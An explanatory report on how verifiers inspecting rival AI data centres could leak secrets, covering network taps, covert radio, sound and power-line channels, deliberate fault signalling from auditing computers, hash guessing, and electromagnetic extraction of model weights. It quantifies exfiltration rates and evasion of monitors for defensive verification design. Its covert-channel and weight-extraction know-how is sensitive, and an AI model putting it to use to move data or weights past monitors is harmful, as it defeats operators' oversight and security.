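# Leaks to the verifier from monitored AI data centres: radio emissions, sound, and compromised inspectors or guards

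## What a verifier could take from a monitored data centre, and how fast

AI verification means checking whether a state keeps the rules on artificial intelligence it has agreed with other states. Such rules might cap the size of the models anyone trains, or allow only registered models to run. Large models need data centres, buildings that hold thousands of specialised chips, so most proposals put the checks there. Rival powers have not yet signed such an agreement, but *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, estimated that states could verify AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

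To inspect a data centre, a state has to bring equipment and people close to some of its rival's most valuable secrets, and it may use that access to steal them.

Suppose the United States and China sign an agreement, and one of the data centres it covers is in the United States. Chinese technicians fit network taps, which copy the traffic on a cable, to every fibre that leaves the computer hall. They also install sensors that pick up stray radio signals and sound. Chinese inspectors occasionally enter the hall to count chips and look for signs of tampering. Americans run the machines and guard the site. The United States is the prover, the party that owns and runs the data centre and must show that it follows the rules. China is the verifier, the party that checks. At a data centre in China, the two would swap roles.

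This scene draws on published proposals. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security and examine the case for taps and sensors.

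Taps are of little use unless they catch all the traffic, so the computers need a monitoring boundary that information should cross only on watched links. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. Each tap computes hashes, short fingerprints that commit the prover to the data without revealing it, and an auditor can later demand the data behind a given hash for a confidential check. The boundary can enclose a whole data centre or a much smaller unit. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026), a June working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety group, suggests enclosing groups of a few hundred chips in data centres that mainly answer users' requests.

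The boundary exists mainly to stop a cheating prover, who might run forbidden models and smuggle the results past the taps. A verifier trying to steal information would have to get it across the same boundary, but has the advantage that some of its own equipment is already inside.

### What there is to steal

Cankaya assumes that the verifier is a government that works with its domestic companies, has some of the most advanced hacking capabilities in the world, and wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Baker and colleagues warn that, without strong precautions, a manufacturer could build hidden functions for espionage or sabotage into taps and sensors. They add that in arms control it has long been politically crucial for verification methods to avoid exposing national security secrets and, to a lesser extent, trade secrets.

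The secrets differ greatly in size. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it. For a large model, they may fill a terabyte (TB), which is 8 trillion bits. Code is far smaller. The details that make a training run succeed, such as the arrangement of the network or the settings of the optimiser, may fit on a few pages. Training data can be vast, but a thief may want only the rare parts. Customer data consists of the questions people and firms send to the model and the answers they get back, some of which would interest a foreign intelligence service.

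Encryption keys are tiny, commonly 256 bits, or about one thirty-billionth of a terabyte. A thief who already holds an encrypted copy of the weights needs only the key to read them. Cankaya's design reduces this risk with its rule that confidential data should not leave the facility, even in encrypted form.

### Listening and sending

A chip's power draw, electromagnetic emissions and timing vary with the operations it performs and the data it processes, so an attacker who measures them can sometimes work out the data. A physical by-product that reveals a computation in this way is called a side channel. In the security glossary kept by NIST, the US standards agency, the *side channel* entry lists execution time, power consumption and electromagnetic emanations among the things an attacker might observe, and encryption keys among the usual targets. The *Side-Channel Attack* entry adds sound.

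A covert channel is a hidden path that someone uses to send information deliberately. In an example from NIST's *covert timing channel* entry, one program changes how heavily it uses a shared resource, and a second program reads the message from the resulting delays. Unlike a side channel, a covert channel requires a compromised device, according to *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods* (2026), a survey of security for neurotechnology.

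Passive listening and deliberate transmission can use the same physics, and writers on AI verification often call both "side channels". The distinction matters a great deal to the prover. A listener gets only what the machine happens to emit, much of which may be unrelated to any secret, while a thief with a planted program or a doctored device can choose the secret and send exactly those bits.

Any leak needs a source, a path and a receiver. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a survey of the physical ways out of a data centre, describes a 2020 experiment in which researchers pointed a telescope from outside at a light bulb in a room. People's voices made the bulb vibrate very slightly (the source), the light carried the flicker out of the room (the path), and a sensor on the telescope picked it up (the receiver). The researchers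 recovered the conversation in real time. Silence in the room, a curtain or the loss of the telescope would each have prevented this, and a prover likewise needs to remove only the source, the path or the receiver to stop a leak.

Cankaya lists three routes by which a malicious verifier could extract information. The first is the official fibre link. The taps have to report their hashes to the verifier, and a malicious tap could try to hide extra information in that legitimate stream. The second is physical side channels, including radio and sound, if they cross the facility's boundary unnoticed. The third is inspectors and guards, whom the verifier could compromise. To counter this, Cankaya would let the prover insist on inspection teams whose members come from diverse backgrounds and watch one another. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear arms control, where the host's representatives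 accompany inspectors continuously. They concede that bribery might still get around such measures, but add that a prover already runs this risk whenever it keeps secrets in its own data centres.

### The speed limit on a leak

Physics caps the speed of any channel, whoever uses it. The cap is the Shannon–Hartley formula:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity, the largest number of bits per second that the channel can carry reliably. B is the bandwidth, the width in hertz of the frequency band available to the sender. S is the signal power at the receiver and N is the noise power there, so S/N is the signal-to-noise ratio. The logarithm is to base 2 because capacity is measured in bits. Engineers usually quote the ratio in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB is a factor of 10 and 20 dB a factor of 100.

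MIRI applies the formula to power cables. Commercial filters for these cables typically let low frequencies through, and MIRI assumes this gap is 10 kHz wide. If signal and noise are equally strong (S/N = 1, or 0 dB), the logarithm is 1 and the cable can carry 10,000 bit/s. A signal 100 times stronger than the noise (20 dB) raises this to about 66,600 bit/s, less than seven times as much. The prover benefits from weakening the signal below the noise, because capacity then falls much faster. With a signal 100 times weaker than the noise (−20 dB), the cable can carry about 144 bit/s, and each further 10 dB cuts that by very nearly a factor of ten.

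These capacities are upper limits, and real equipment stays below them. But the capacities of separate channels add up. MIRI counts 64 power cables for a group of eight server racks, which together could carry between 640 kbit/s and 4.3 Mbit/s if nobody added noise or better filters.

### How long each secret takes

Dividing the size of a secret by the speed of a channel gives the time a thief needs. Four speeds cover a useful range.

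The slowest rate is 20 bit/s, which *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports for two colluding programs on separate graphics chips (GPUs) in one server. That channel never left the machine, so it is no evidence of a leak across a monitoring boundary, but it shows what a very slow channel can carry. It transmitted 512 random bits without error, and the experimenters judged 20 to 50 bit/s enough to steal a key or a short secret. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) reports 133 bit/s through the magnetic field of GPUs, after the researchers planted a program on the machine. The third rate, 5 kbit/s, is in the range that MIRI would tolerate in its proposal for catching provers who smuggle data. The fastest, 100 kbit/s, is a laboratory result that MIRI cites for radio emissions from ordinary memory chips, received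 through 15 cm of concrete.

| Secret | Size | 20 bit/s | 133 bit/s | 5 kbit/s | 100 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 13 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| Ten pages of design notes | 30 kB | 3.3 hours | 30 minutes | 48 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Code | 1 MB | 4.6 days | 17 hours | 27 minutes | 80 seconds |
| Model with 70 billion parameters, 8 bits each | 70 GB | 890 years | 130 years | 3.5 years | 65 days |
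| Large model | 1 TB | 12,700 years | 1,900 years | 51 years | 2.5 years |

A slow channel therefore threatens keys, code and design details long before it threatens a whole model. At 133 bit/s, a thief could take a key within seconds and a megabyte of code within a day, but the weights of a large model would probably take many centuries. Even a few dozen numbers can be valuable. Fifty training settings at 32 bits each total 1,600 bits, which would take 12 seconds to leak at the same speed.

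Model weights are no longer safe at a leak rate of 100 kbit/s, at which a thief could copy the smaller model in about two months. The risk is much greater if the thief can use many channels at once. MIRI calculates a rate of 4.3 Mbit/s for 64 unprotected power cables, at which a terabyte would take about three weeks.

Errors slow the theft a little. In the experiment with two graphics chips, the share of wrong bits was 1 to 2 per cent in three further transmissions at 20 bit/s and rose to about 9 per cent at 100 bit/s. One wrong bit ruins a key, and at an error rate of 1 per cent a 256-bit key arrives intact only about one time in thirteen. The sender therefore has to add redundancy, which might lengthen a two-second transmission to ten seconds.

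The acceptable leak rate also depends on who is suspected. MIRI tolerates a few kilobits per second because its concern is a prover secretly training or running models. This limit seems reasonable for that purpose, since covert training needs far more traffic. But a prover worried about theft could lose 54 MB a day at 5 kbit/s, enough to hold a great deal of source code. Cankaya sets a much stricter standard for the auditing environment, a small isolated set of computers where the verifier's machines handle the prover's actual data. There, even a leak of fewer than ten bits could matter.

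### Getting caught

All these times assume that nobody interrupts the thief. Whether anyone does depends on how much the thief minds being discovered. Cryptographers usually planned for either a "semi-honest" opponent, which follows the rules but tries to learn from what it sees, or a "malicious" one, which will do anything and is inefficient to defend against. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010), Aumann and Lindell put a covert adversary between the two, which cheats only when it expects not to be caught. They thought this described much behaviour in business, politics and diplomacy, where exposure brings embarrassment and loss of reputation.

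The deterrence factor, written ε, measures protection on a scale from 0 to 1. If a way of cheating succeeds with probability p, the honest side must catch the cheat with probability at least ε × p. With ε = ½, a trick that works 80 per cent of the time must be discovered at least 40 per cent of the time. Theft can still succeed under this guarantee, which ensures only a fair chance of exposure. Cankaya applies the idea to treaties with a rule of thumb that cheating is not worthwhile once the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. If the chance of detection is one in ten, that loss must be more than ten times the expected gain.

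The duration of a leak matters as much as its speed. If, for illustration, the prover has a 1 per cent chance each day of noticing a hidden transmitter, independent of other days, a transmitter that runs for a year goes unnoticed with a probability of about 2.5 per cent. Sending the 70 GB model at 5 kbit/s would take three and a half years. A key takes seconds to send, so the thief faces the daily risk only once. Aumann and Lindell distinguish a stronger form of their guarantee, in which a caught cheat learns nothing, from a weaker one, in which the cheat learns the secrets even when caught. They compare the weaker form to letting a caught bank robber keep the money. Key theft resembles the weaker form because the thief can still use the key after being caught, at least until the prover replaces it.

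Cankaya raises two weaknesses in the deterrent. An attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the monitoring equipment and use only the tricks that work reliably. The cause of an anomaly also isn't self-evident, and a verifier that can pass off a suspicious signal as a malfunction faces milder consequences if caught.

The deterrent also works only if there is something to detect. A sender needs a program or a piece of hardware in place and has to put energy into the air, the cables or the walls, so the prover can watch for the signal and search for whatever is sending it. A receiver outside the fence emits nothing useful to a searcher and alters nothing inside the data centre. The prover might never learn that it was there, so ε is close to zero and the threat of exposure has little effect.

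Listening from inside the hall falls between the two. The verifier has a legitimate reason to keep radio and sound sensors there, and these can also pick up leaks. But their recordings still have to reach the verifier, over a link the prover can monitor or in the luggage of an inspector the prover can search. The prover has no such check on a listener outside the fence, so it has to use metal, distance or added noise to make S/N in the formula so small that the listener can hear almost nothing.

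## The 2026 MIRI design for checking AI computing between rivals

Cankaya's working paper is a plan for checking a rival's AI data centre without giving the checker a way to steal from it. Nobody has built the system yet, and Cankaya published the draft so that specialists could point out its mistakes. Taps would fingerprint the data centre's traffic, and the two sides would examine only a small random sample of that traffic.

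Suppose a drug company asks a model in the American data centre about an unpatented compound, and the model replies. Chinese-made devices may handle this exchange at two points. The tap reads it as it crosses the boundary. If the verifier later picks it for a check, a computer in the auditing environment reads it again, along with the model that produced the reply. Cankaya thinks no prover would accept the plan unless it could always confirm exactly what enters and leaves those devices.

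### At the tap

The question arrives encrypted, and a gateway near the edge of the data centre decrypts it. Cankaya and colleagues suggest placing the tap just behind that gateway, where it would handle both the question and the reply as readable text. If the prover also encrypts traffic inside the building, the tap can hash the encrypted version instead. The prover stores the keys and hands them over for an audit once they are no longer in use. This would leave a malicious tap much less to steal.

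The drug company's question travels in one stream with other customers' messages, file transfers and the staff's own connections, and the tap does not separate them. Networks cut the stream into small units called packets, and the tap computes one hash for each group of packets. Cankaya wants the tap to use fixed circuits and no software, so that an attacker has nothing to reprogram. The tap sends no timestamps, because the last digits of a very precise time could carry hidden bits. Instead, both sides note when each hash arrives.

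Baker and colleagues would let the prover scan the verifier's devices, take apart a random sample of them and oversee their manufacture. Cankaya assumes such inspections can fail. Researchers have sabotaged chips by changing only the trace impurities that control how a chip conducts, a change that is nearly impossible to spot even with an electron microscope. Cankaya's design therefore treats the tap as hostile and focuses on what it can send.

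Stolen data could leave the data centre in customer traffic. The "Secure Gateway Device" that Cankaya and colleagues designed combines the tap with an active warden, which receives each passing packet, overwrites the parts where someone could hide a message, and sends it on at a fixed rhythm. The warden is mainly meant to stop a cheating prover, but a thief could also use it. Some numbers in a packet have to be unpredictable, because an outsider who guessed them could hijack the connection. If the verifier alone chose these numbers, it could use them to send stolen data out to the internet.

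Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol. A device from each side commits to a number before it learns the other's. Both devices then reveal their numbers, and the two combined give the value that the warden must write. Neither side can control the result if its rival's number is random. Each side can also watch the outgoing packets to confirm that the warden used the agreed values in the agreed order.

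### The fibre to the verifier

The tap sends its hashes to the verifier over a separate fibre. A splitter on that fibre sends part of the light to the prover. The splitter is little more than two glass fibres fused together. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. The prover has its own copy of the traffic, so it can compute the same hashes and compare them with what the tap sent. If a tap slipped a line of the drug company's question into the stream, the prover would find bits that should not be there.

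This comparison covers the bits but not the light that carries them. A doctored transmitter could slightly vary the timing or wavelength of its pulses, and the prover's receiver might miss it. The prover's own equipment therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and sends the same bits on with a fresh laser, in batches or at random moments, which removes any such variations. The prover could then tamper with the hashes, so another splitter returns a copy of the outgoing light to the verifier's device, which checks that nothing has changed.

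This link is probably the safest part of the design, since the prover can predict every bit that should cross it.

Even correct hashes can leak information. Nobody can run a hash function backwards, but an attacker can guess a text, hash it and check whether the result matches. Cankaya and colleagues describe a bad case in which the data centre sends its replies one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each in a predictable wrapper, and the tap hashes each message separately. A model's vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could read every reply in full with a table of about 200,000 hashes.

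Several tokens per hash make guessing much harder. A specialised chip of the kind used for Bitcoin mining can compute about 200 trillion hashes a second, or 5.2 × 10²⁰ in a month. The longest sequence of tokens it could guess by trying every combination is

log(5.2 × 10²⁰) / log(200,000) ≈ 3.9 tokens.

Real text is more predictable than that. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each word, the same chip could guess nearly seven tokens, and a thousand such chips could guess only one more. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message. Alternatively, the tap could compute each hash over 100 packets, which would solve the problem even with one token per message. The researchers also note that wrappers often include details the verifier doesn't know, such as the time of the reply. The time alone would give little protection, because the verifier knows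 roughly when each hash arrived.

The verifier can also count the hashes to estimate how busy the data centre is. It may learn more from the manifest, the prover's own list of which hashes belong to which files or conversations. Cankaya would let the prover publish a version with broad labels, such as "prompt completion", to help the verifier choose what to check, and the prover would decide how much this version reveals.

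### In the auditing environment

Weeks or years later, the verifier may choose the hash that covers the drug company's exchange and challenge the prover to produce the data behind it. The challenge enters the auditing environment over a one-way link, which has a laser only at the verifier's end and a light detector only at the other end. An optical isolator between them lets light through in one direction only. The prover watches both sides of the isolator through splitters and should never see light coming back.

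The prover then supplies the original traffic and everything needed to repeat the computation, including the exact model weights. This step is the most dangerous for the prover because the verifier's computer in the auditing environment is programmable and holds the model, whereas the tap had a fixed circuit and handled only passing messages.

Cankaya would put at least three small groups of computers in the environment, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They should come from different suppliers and share as little code as possible, so that one flaw does not affect them all. Each group sits in its own isolated enclosure, and splitters send every group the same inputs. Each group reassembles the exchange, checks it against the hash, and runs the model again to see whether it gives the same reply. It then checks whether the rules allowed this model and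 this use.

The environment releases a result only if all three groups produce the same one. If a verifier's computer added part of the model to its result, that result wouldn't match the other two, and the environment would release nothing. When the groups find no violation, the default result is just the challenged hashes, which the verifier already has. If they find one, the result might point to the hashes of the suspicious data. Like the tap's hashes, the result leaves through splitters and the prover's own re-transmission equipment.

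The environment can be small because the number of checks does not depend on the size of the data centre. If a fraction p of the records is false, n random checks catch at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 300 checks, the verifier has a 95 per cent chance of catching a prover that falsifies 1 per cent of its records. If the prover falsifies only 0.1 per cent, the verifier needs 3,000 checks for the same chance.

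### Leaking by failing

Comparing the results cannot stop the verifier's computer from leaking information through deliberate errors. When it produces a wrong result, the three results differ, the environment releases nothing, and the verifier outside notices the missing result. Cankaya puts the leak at one bit per event, since the computer can either fail or work normally.

Even one leaked bit can matter, because the computer that sends it can first analyse everything it holds. The computer could use that bit to answer a yes-or-no question that the verifier cares about, such as whether the prover's armed forces use this model.

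Cankaya's remedy is a fault budget, a failure rate that both sides agree on in advance. A higher rate raises suspicion and triggers an investigation.

Suppose the environment carries out 1,000 audits a day and the verifier's computer has found a 256-bit encryption key. Without a budget, the computer can leak the key in about six hours by sending one bit with each audit. Roughly half the audits would fail, which would be hard to overlook.

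A limit of one fault a day slows the theft a great deal, but the computer can still send about 10 bits a day because the verifier learns which audit failed. The fault can fall on any of 1,000 audits, or there may be none, so there are 1,001 possible messages a day, and log₂(1,001) is about 10. Cankaya and colleagues use similar reasoning for a prover who fakes hardware failures, and estimate that one interrupted reply of up to 8,000 tokens can carry 13 bits.

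| Agreed limit | Most the computer can send | Time to leak the key |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 bits a day | 6 hours |
| One fault a day | 10 bits a day | 26 days |
| One fault a month | 15 bits a month | 17 months |
| One fault a month, with all results released together once a day | 5 bits a month | more than 4 years |

The last row shows that when results are released in batches, the verifier learns only on which day a fault happened. The drawback is that a single breakdown holds up a whole day's results.

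The prover can't set the budget to zero, because honest machines fail too. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which a chip caused an unexpected interruption about once every 50,000 hours. At that rate, a rack of 72 chips would fail about once a month. A budget of one fault a month would therefore lead to some investigations of innocent breakdowns, while still letting a patient thief steal 15 bits a month. Replacing encryption keys every few months is an easy way to protect them, but nothing similar protects a fact about the model that stays true.

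Mismatched arithmetic can also cause faults when no one is cheating. AI chips round their results, so the outcome can depend on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya wants the prover to record the details that affect rounding, such as the chip type, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. The other computers could then reproduce the original result exactly, even on different hardware.

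One critic of the draft objected that a single unpredictable component anywhere in the software would break exact repetition, and that freezing everything would slow honest work. The critic later conceded that the burden is smaller for models that only answer users, since the common software for this already gives repeatable results, but maintained that training remains much harder. Another objection was that the AI programs judging whether a use is forbidden will raise false alarms, and a cheating prover could rely on the verifier learning to ignore them. The same problem helps a thief on the verifier's side, since frequent accidental faults make a deliberate one harder to notice.

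### Kilobits for the prover, single bits for the verifier

The design tolerates leaks of kilobits per second to a prover trying to cheat, but hardly a single bit from the auditing environment to a verifier trying to steal data. Cankaya explains that the second limit is stricter because a programmable computer made by the verifier processes weights, customer data and training data in that environment.

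The stricter limit applies to the auditing environment, which Cankaya thinks may need only three server racks, while a data centre can fill a whole building. Guards can watch three racks constantly, and metal enclosures or jammers would be affordable, though they would be too expensive for a large hall. This makes the limit more plausible, although nobody has yet shown that a room of working AI computers can meet it.

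Even the looser limit is hard to meet at present. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that someone who controls all the replies of a data centre with 200,000 chips could hide about 0.1 bits in each token without failing the best current checks. That adds up to 40 Mbit/s, enough to send out a terabyte of weights in under three days. Their estimate concerns a cheating prover, but a thief who had broken into the prover's servers could use the same method and collect the weights by posing as a customer. Exact repetition would therefore also protect an honest prover, since an audit could expose replies altered to smuggle out the model.

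### Where to put the room

If every data centre has its own auditing environment, the prover's secrets never leave the data centre. But each extra environment is another place where the verifier's computers could leak. A shared environment would be easier to guard, but the prover would have to send its most sensitive data there. Cankaya leans towards one in each data centre but leaves the question open.

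Baker and colleagues divide the work differently. The verifier supplies, secures and operates "trusted clusters", small groups of computers that may be away from the data centre. The prover controls the space around them, called the outer room, where it blocks stray cables and radio waves, searches operators as they leave and limits how much information comes out. If the prover knows which tests the verifier will run, it can also predict part of the results, which leaves a thief less room to hide information in them.

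The trusted cluster has no rival set of computers that must give the same answer before anything leaves. Its prover mainly limits how much information leaves, whereas Cankaya's prover can check the exact content. The difference grows if human auditors design new tests as they go, because they need to see intermediate results. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping those results very small, or using AI auditors whose memory the parties can wipe afterwards.

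*Verification for International AI Governance*, from an Oxford group, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together. The prover would send its data there in encrypted form, and hashes would show that the data was unaltered. Chips with "confidential computing" features, which keep data hidden even from whoever runs the machine, would then check it, and both sides would see only the result. The centre would then delete the data in a way that both sides could confirm.

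The neutral centre needs fewer rooms but depends on chips that both rivals trust. Baker and colleagues give reasons for doubt. According to Intel, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's confidential computing and related security features. A thief could also copy the encrypted data on its way to the centre and steal the key later. Cankaya's design avoids both problems by keeping the data at home and requiring each party to trust only its own computers, but it has more rooms to guard.

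The Oxford group also considers human assessors for cases that software cannot settle. They would work in the neutral centre and send out one bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag visible from far away. Because nobody can wipe their memories, the assessors might have to accept a ban on working for governments or major AI companies for some years, or even live in isolation. The group thinks isolation would be unworkable in most cases.

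A more radical solution is to use zero-knowledge proofs, which let the prover show mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the data behind it. The verifier's devices would then never handle readable data. Cankaya treats this as a backup plan until the technique matures. In one experiment, a single chip needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a model with 13 billion parameters over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, 100 chips could check about 11,000 requests a day. If all passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules.

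Standard versions of these proofs hide the weights but require the prover to publish the model's architecture, such as the number and type of its layers, which an AI company may want to keep secret. Researchers have built proofs that hide the architecture too, but for an older kind of network used mainly on images.

### What the papers leave open

Both papers assume that the data centre has no hidden connection to the outside. Cankaya and colleagues state that their device protects only the links that pass through it, and that radio emissions, power cables and heat are separate problems. They have tested parts of the idea in a software simulation at about 39 Mbit/s, far below the 100 Gbit/s of a typical link at the edge of a data centre. Other engineers have built active wardens that run at that speed, but they used programmable network switches, and Cankaya would prefer fixed circuits because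 they are harder to sabotage.

The prover's re-transmission equipment cleans only the light in the fibre. A malicious tap also has electronics and a power supply, so it could try to send the drug company's question by radio or along its power cable. The verifier's computers in the auditing environment could try the same. Cankaya lists the power supply and secure installation of both as unsolved problems.

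The auditing environment has to be much stricter, as the figures for power cables show. MIRI calculated that a filtered cable with a weak signal could carry 144 bit/s. That is low enough to guard against a cheating prover, at least for one cable, but a thief could send ten bits at that rate in less than a tenth of a second. By the Shannon–Hartley formula, keeping a year's leakage below ten bits would require a signal about 45 billion times weaker than the noise (−107 dB).

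In Cankaya's design, the verifier's radio and sound sensors would send out only an alarm. But someone could doctor a sensor to raise false alarms, just as they could doctor a computer to fail, so the number of alarms would need a limit too.

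## Experiments on the radio and magnetic emissions of AI chips

Cankaya's splitters and one-way links control what travels through the fibres, but not the radio waves and magnetic fields that every working chip gives off. Researchers have recorded these emissions from GPUs and other chips that run AI models, and some have recovered weights, designs or words from the recordings. How much they recovered depended mostly on how close they were to the chip and how much they already knew.

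### Why a chip radiates

A chip computes by switching billions of transistors on and off. Each switch moves a little electric charge, and moving charge creates a magnetic field. When the current changes quickly, some of the energy radiates away as radio waves. In their work on signalling through magnetic fields, Xiao and colleagues put the current in a GPU's power cable at about 30 amperes and the field around it at about 100 microtesla, roughly twice the strength of the Earth's magnetic field.

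The strongest radio signals come from parts that repeat one movement at a steady rhythm, such as the clock that paces the memory and the regulators that supply the voltage. These parts produce a steady tone, and the chip's work makes the tone stronger or weaker. An AM radio station sends music in the same way. Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, describe the signal as a product:

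signal(t) = carrier(t) × activity(t)

The carrier is the tone, and the activity at time t is mainly traffic to and from the GPU's memory. A listener who removes the tone gets a curve showing how busy the memory is at each moment.

A model's design is far easier to infer from that curve than its weights are. The curve changes a great deal when the model moves from one layer to the next, and each layer can last for several thousandths of a second. The value of a single weight has a much smaller effect, because it only changes how many bits flip in one small memory on the chip, for about a billionth of a second, while thousands of other calculations are under way.

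Regulators limit the energy a device may radiate at any one frequency, so manufacturers already have a reason to keep emissions down. Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Graphics Peeping Unit*, explain that many memory clocks would exceed those limits, so graphics cards constantly vary the clock's speed slightly. This satisfies the rules by spreading the energy over a range of frequencies, without reducing the total.

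The team examined six AMD and NVIDIA cards and found a strong signal from the memory clock but almost none from the computing cores' clock. When the workload changes, a card switches its memory to a different speed, which shifts the signal's frequency. From these shifts alone, the researchers could tell which web page someone had opened, with up to 93.2 per cent accuracy from 6 metres away. Locking the memory at one speed removed the shifts but exposed another leak on many cards, which was about as useful to an attacker. NVIDIA told the researchers it would consider their findings in future designs. AMD said it had found no effective fix.

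### Near field and far field

Close to a chip, most of the field stays tied to the currents that create it. This near field carries a lot of detail, since a small probe held over one part of the chip picks up mainly that part. The field fades quickly, though. Around a small loop of current, its strength falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth.

Farther from the chip, in the far field, radiated radio waves dominate. Their strength falls only in inverse proportion to distance, so doubling the distance halves it. This lets a listener work from farther away, but the signal is less distinct because it mixes emissions from the whole machine with Wi-Fi and other nearby transmitters.

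Engineers commonly put the boundary at

R = 2D² / λ,

where D is the largest dimension of the source and λ is the wavelength. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, applied this to an NVIDIA RTX 4090, a powerful graphics card for home computers. The chip is 2.5 cm across and the wavelength they studied was about 12 cm, so the far field would begin about 1 cm away. They cautioned that the chip may not be the part that radiates. If a circuit board 30 cm long did the radiating, the same formula would put the boundary at 1.5 metres, and an antenna 1 metre away would still be in the near field. A prover planning its defences can rely on the measured distances more than on the labels.

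### How an attacker works out a weight

Suppose an attacker knows that a weight is either 5 or 6. The chip multiplies the weight by an input and writes the product in binary into a register that held zero. Changing each digit from 0 to 1 uses a little energy.

If the input is 3, a weight of 5 gives 15 (1111 in binary, four ones) and a weight of 6 gives 18 (10010, two ones). If the input is 5, the products are 25 (11001, three ones) and 30 (11110, four ones). So a chip with a weight of 5 should radiate slightly more strongly for the input 3, and a chip with a weight of 6 should radiate more strongly for the input 5. An attacker who knows the inputs can record both runs and see which prediction fits.

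Correlation analysis tests every possible value of a weight, such as all 256 values of an 8-bit weight. For each candidate, the attacker predicts the signal strength in every recording and calculates how well the predictions match the measurements. The correct candidate should have the highest correlation if there are enough recordings to average out the noise.

A correlation calculated from n recordings is off by about 1/√n through chance alone. Say the correct weight has a true correlation of 0.01. After 10,000 recordings the random error is also 0.01, and a wrong candidate can easily come out on top. After 250,000 the error has shrunk to 0.002, and the correct candidate stands at five times that level. If an attacker wants this margin, the number of recordings needed for a true correlation ρ is about

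n ≈ 25 / ρ².

Halving the correlation ρ quadruples the number of recordings an attacker needs. When the signal is much weaker than the noise, ρ² is proportional to the signal-to-noise ratio, so every 10 dB of extra noise or shielding multiplies that number by ten. Noise therefore makes the weights harder to steal, but it can't rule out the theft if the attacker can keep recording for as long as necessary.

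The attacker also has to separate the weights. A neural network multiplies many inputs by many weights and adds the products to a running total. If the chip adds one product at a time, the attacker can recover the weights one after another, using each result to work out the next. Many chips add several products at once. With four 8-bit weights, the attacker has to distinguish 4.3 billion possible combinations instead of 256 possible values. An attacker who can choose the inputs avoids this by setting three of the four inputs to zero.

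### Weights, with a probe beside the chip

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first, as far as they knew, to recover weights from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. They attacked two NVIDIA Jetson boards, small computers for devices such as cameras and drones. They removed the heatsinks, cooled the boards with a fan and put a probe right beside the chip. The researchers knew the design of the image-recognition network the boards ran, but not its weights.

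On the older board, the Jetson Nano, they recovered 9,564 parameters (weights and related numbers) from two layers. They needed up to 20 million recordings, which took ten days to collect and another one or two to line up in time. The analysis took about six minutes per weight, or 40 days for all of them on one machine, though many machines could share the work.

On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, a day of recording was enough to recover 316 weights in the first layer. The researchers could not recover the second layer's weights because the chip combined four weights in each step, which left 4.3 billion candidates, too many for them to test.

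Extracting a larger model mainly takes more analysis. The attacker doesn't necessarily need more recordings, because each one captures the whole run of the model, but must work out every weight. At six minutes per weight, one machine would take about 11 years to work out a million weights, and about 800,000 years for the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier table of leak times. Horvath and colleagues thought that a rich company or a state could extract their whole test network, which has millions of parameters, but a large language model has thousands of times more.

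The *Kraken* experiments, published in March 2026, made better use of each recording than BarraCUDA. A GPU divides its work among small programs called threads, which run in groups of 32. In many AI calculations, the threads in a group apply the same weights to different inputs at the same moment. BarraCUDA predicted the energy use of one thread and treated the rest as noise. Kraken predicted the energy use of the whole group, and could also combine measurements from several moments in a run when the chip reused the same weight.

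The researchers used a probe over an Orin Nano to extract all 288 weights in the first layer of a small image network. They report that 100,000 to 300,000 recordings were enough on average. In the best example, which combined three moments, the correct weight ranked first after 10,000 recordings.

Kraken contrasts this with the millions of recordings that BarraCUDA needed. For the same model of board, however, BarraCUDA had also averaged 300,000, with a maximum of 3 million, so the typical saving looks modest. Kraken's harder target is more significant. It attacked the Tensor Cores, the specialised circuits that GPUs use to run large models, at a higher clock speed. Like BarraCUDA, it relied on chosen inputs, with three out of every four set to zero.

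### Weights from a metre away

The Kraken team's second experiment used an intact RTX 4090 running Llama 3.2 1B, an open language model from Meta with about a billion weights. They placed an antenna 25 cm from the card, then 100 cm away with a pane of glass in between.

The researchers first checked whether the weights affected the signal. They recorded the card's signal many times with one weight held constant and many times with it changing at random. After 300,000 recordings, the two sets differed by more than chance could explain. This shows that there is a leak, but not that anyone can use it to read the weight.

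Horvath and colleagues made 2 million recordings through glass at 100 cm and tried to identify one weight in each of three parts of the model's first layer. Out of 5,106 candidates, the correct value ranked first in one part, fifth in another and twelfth in the third. They got a real result by narrowing the candidates to a dozen under these conditions, but they assumed that the attacker already knew the seven other weights in the same step. Otherwise, there would be up to 4.3 billion times as many candidates for each weight. The researchers concluded that the attack is not yet practical.

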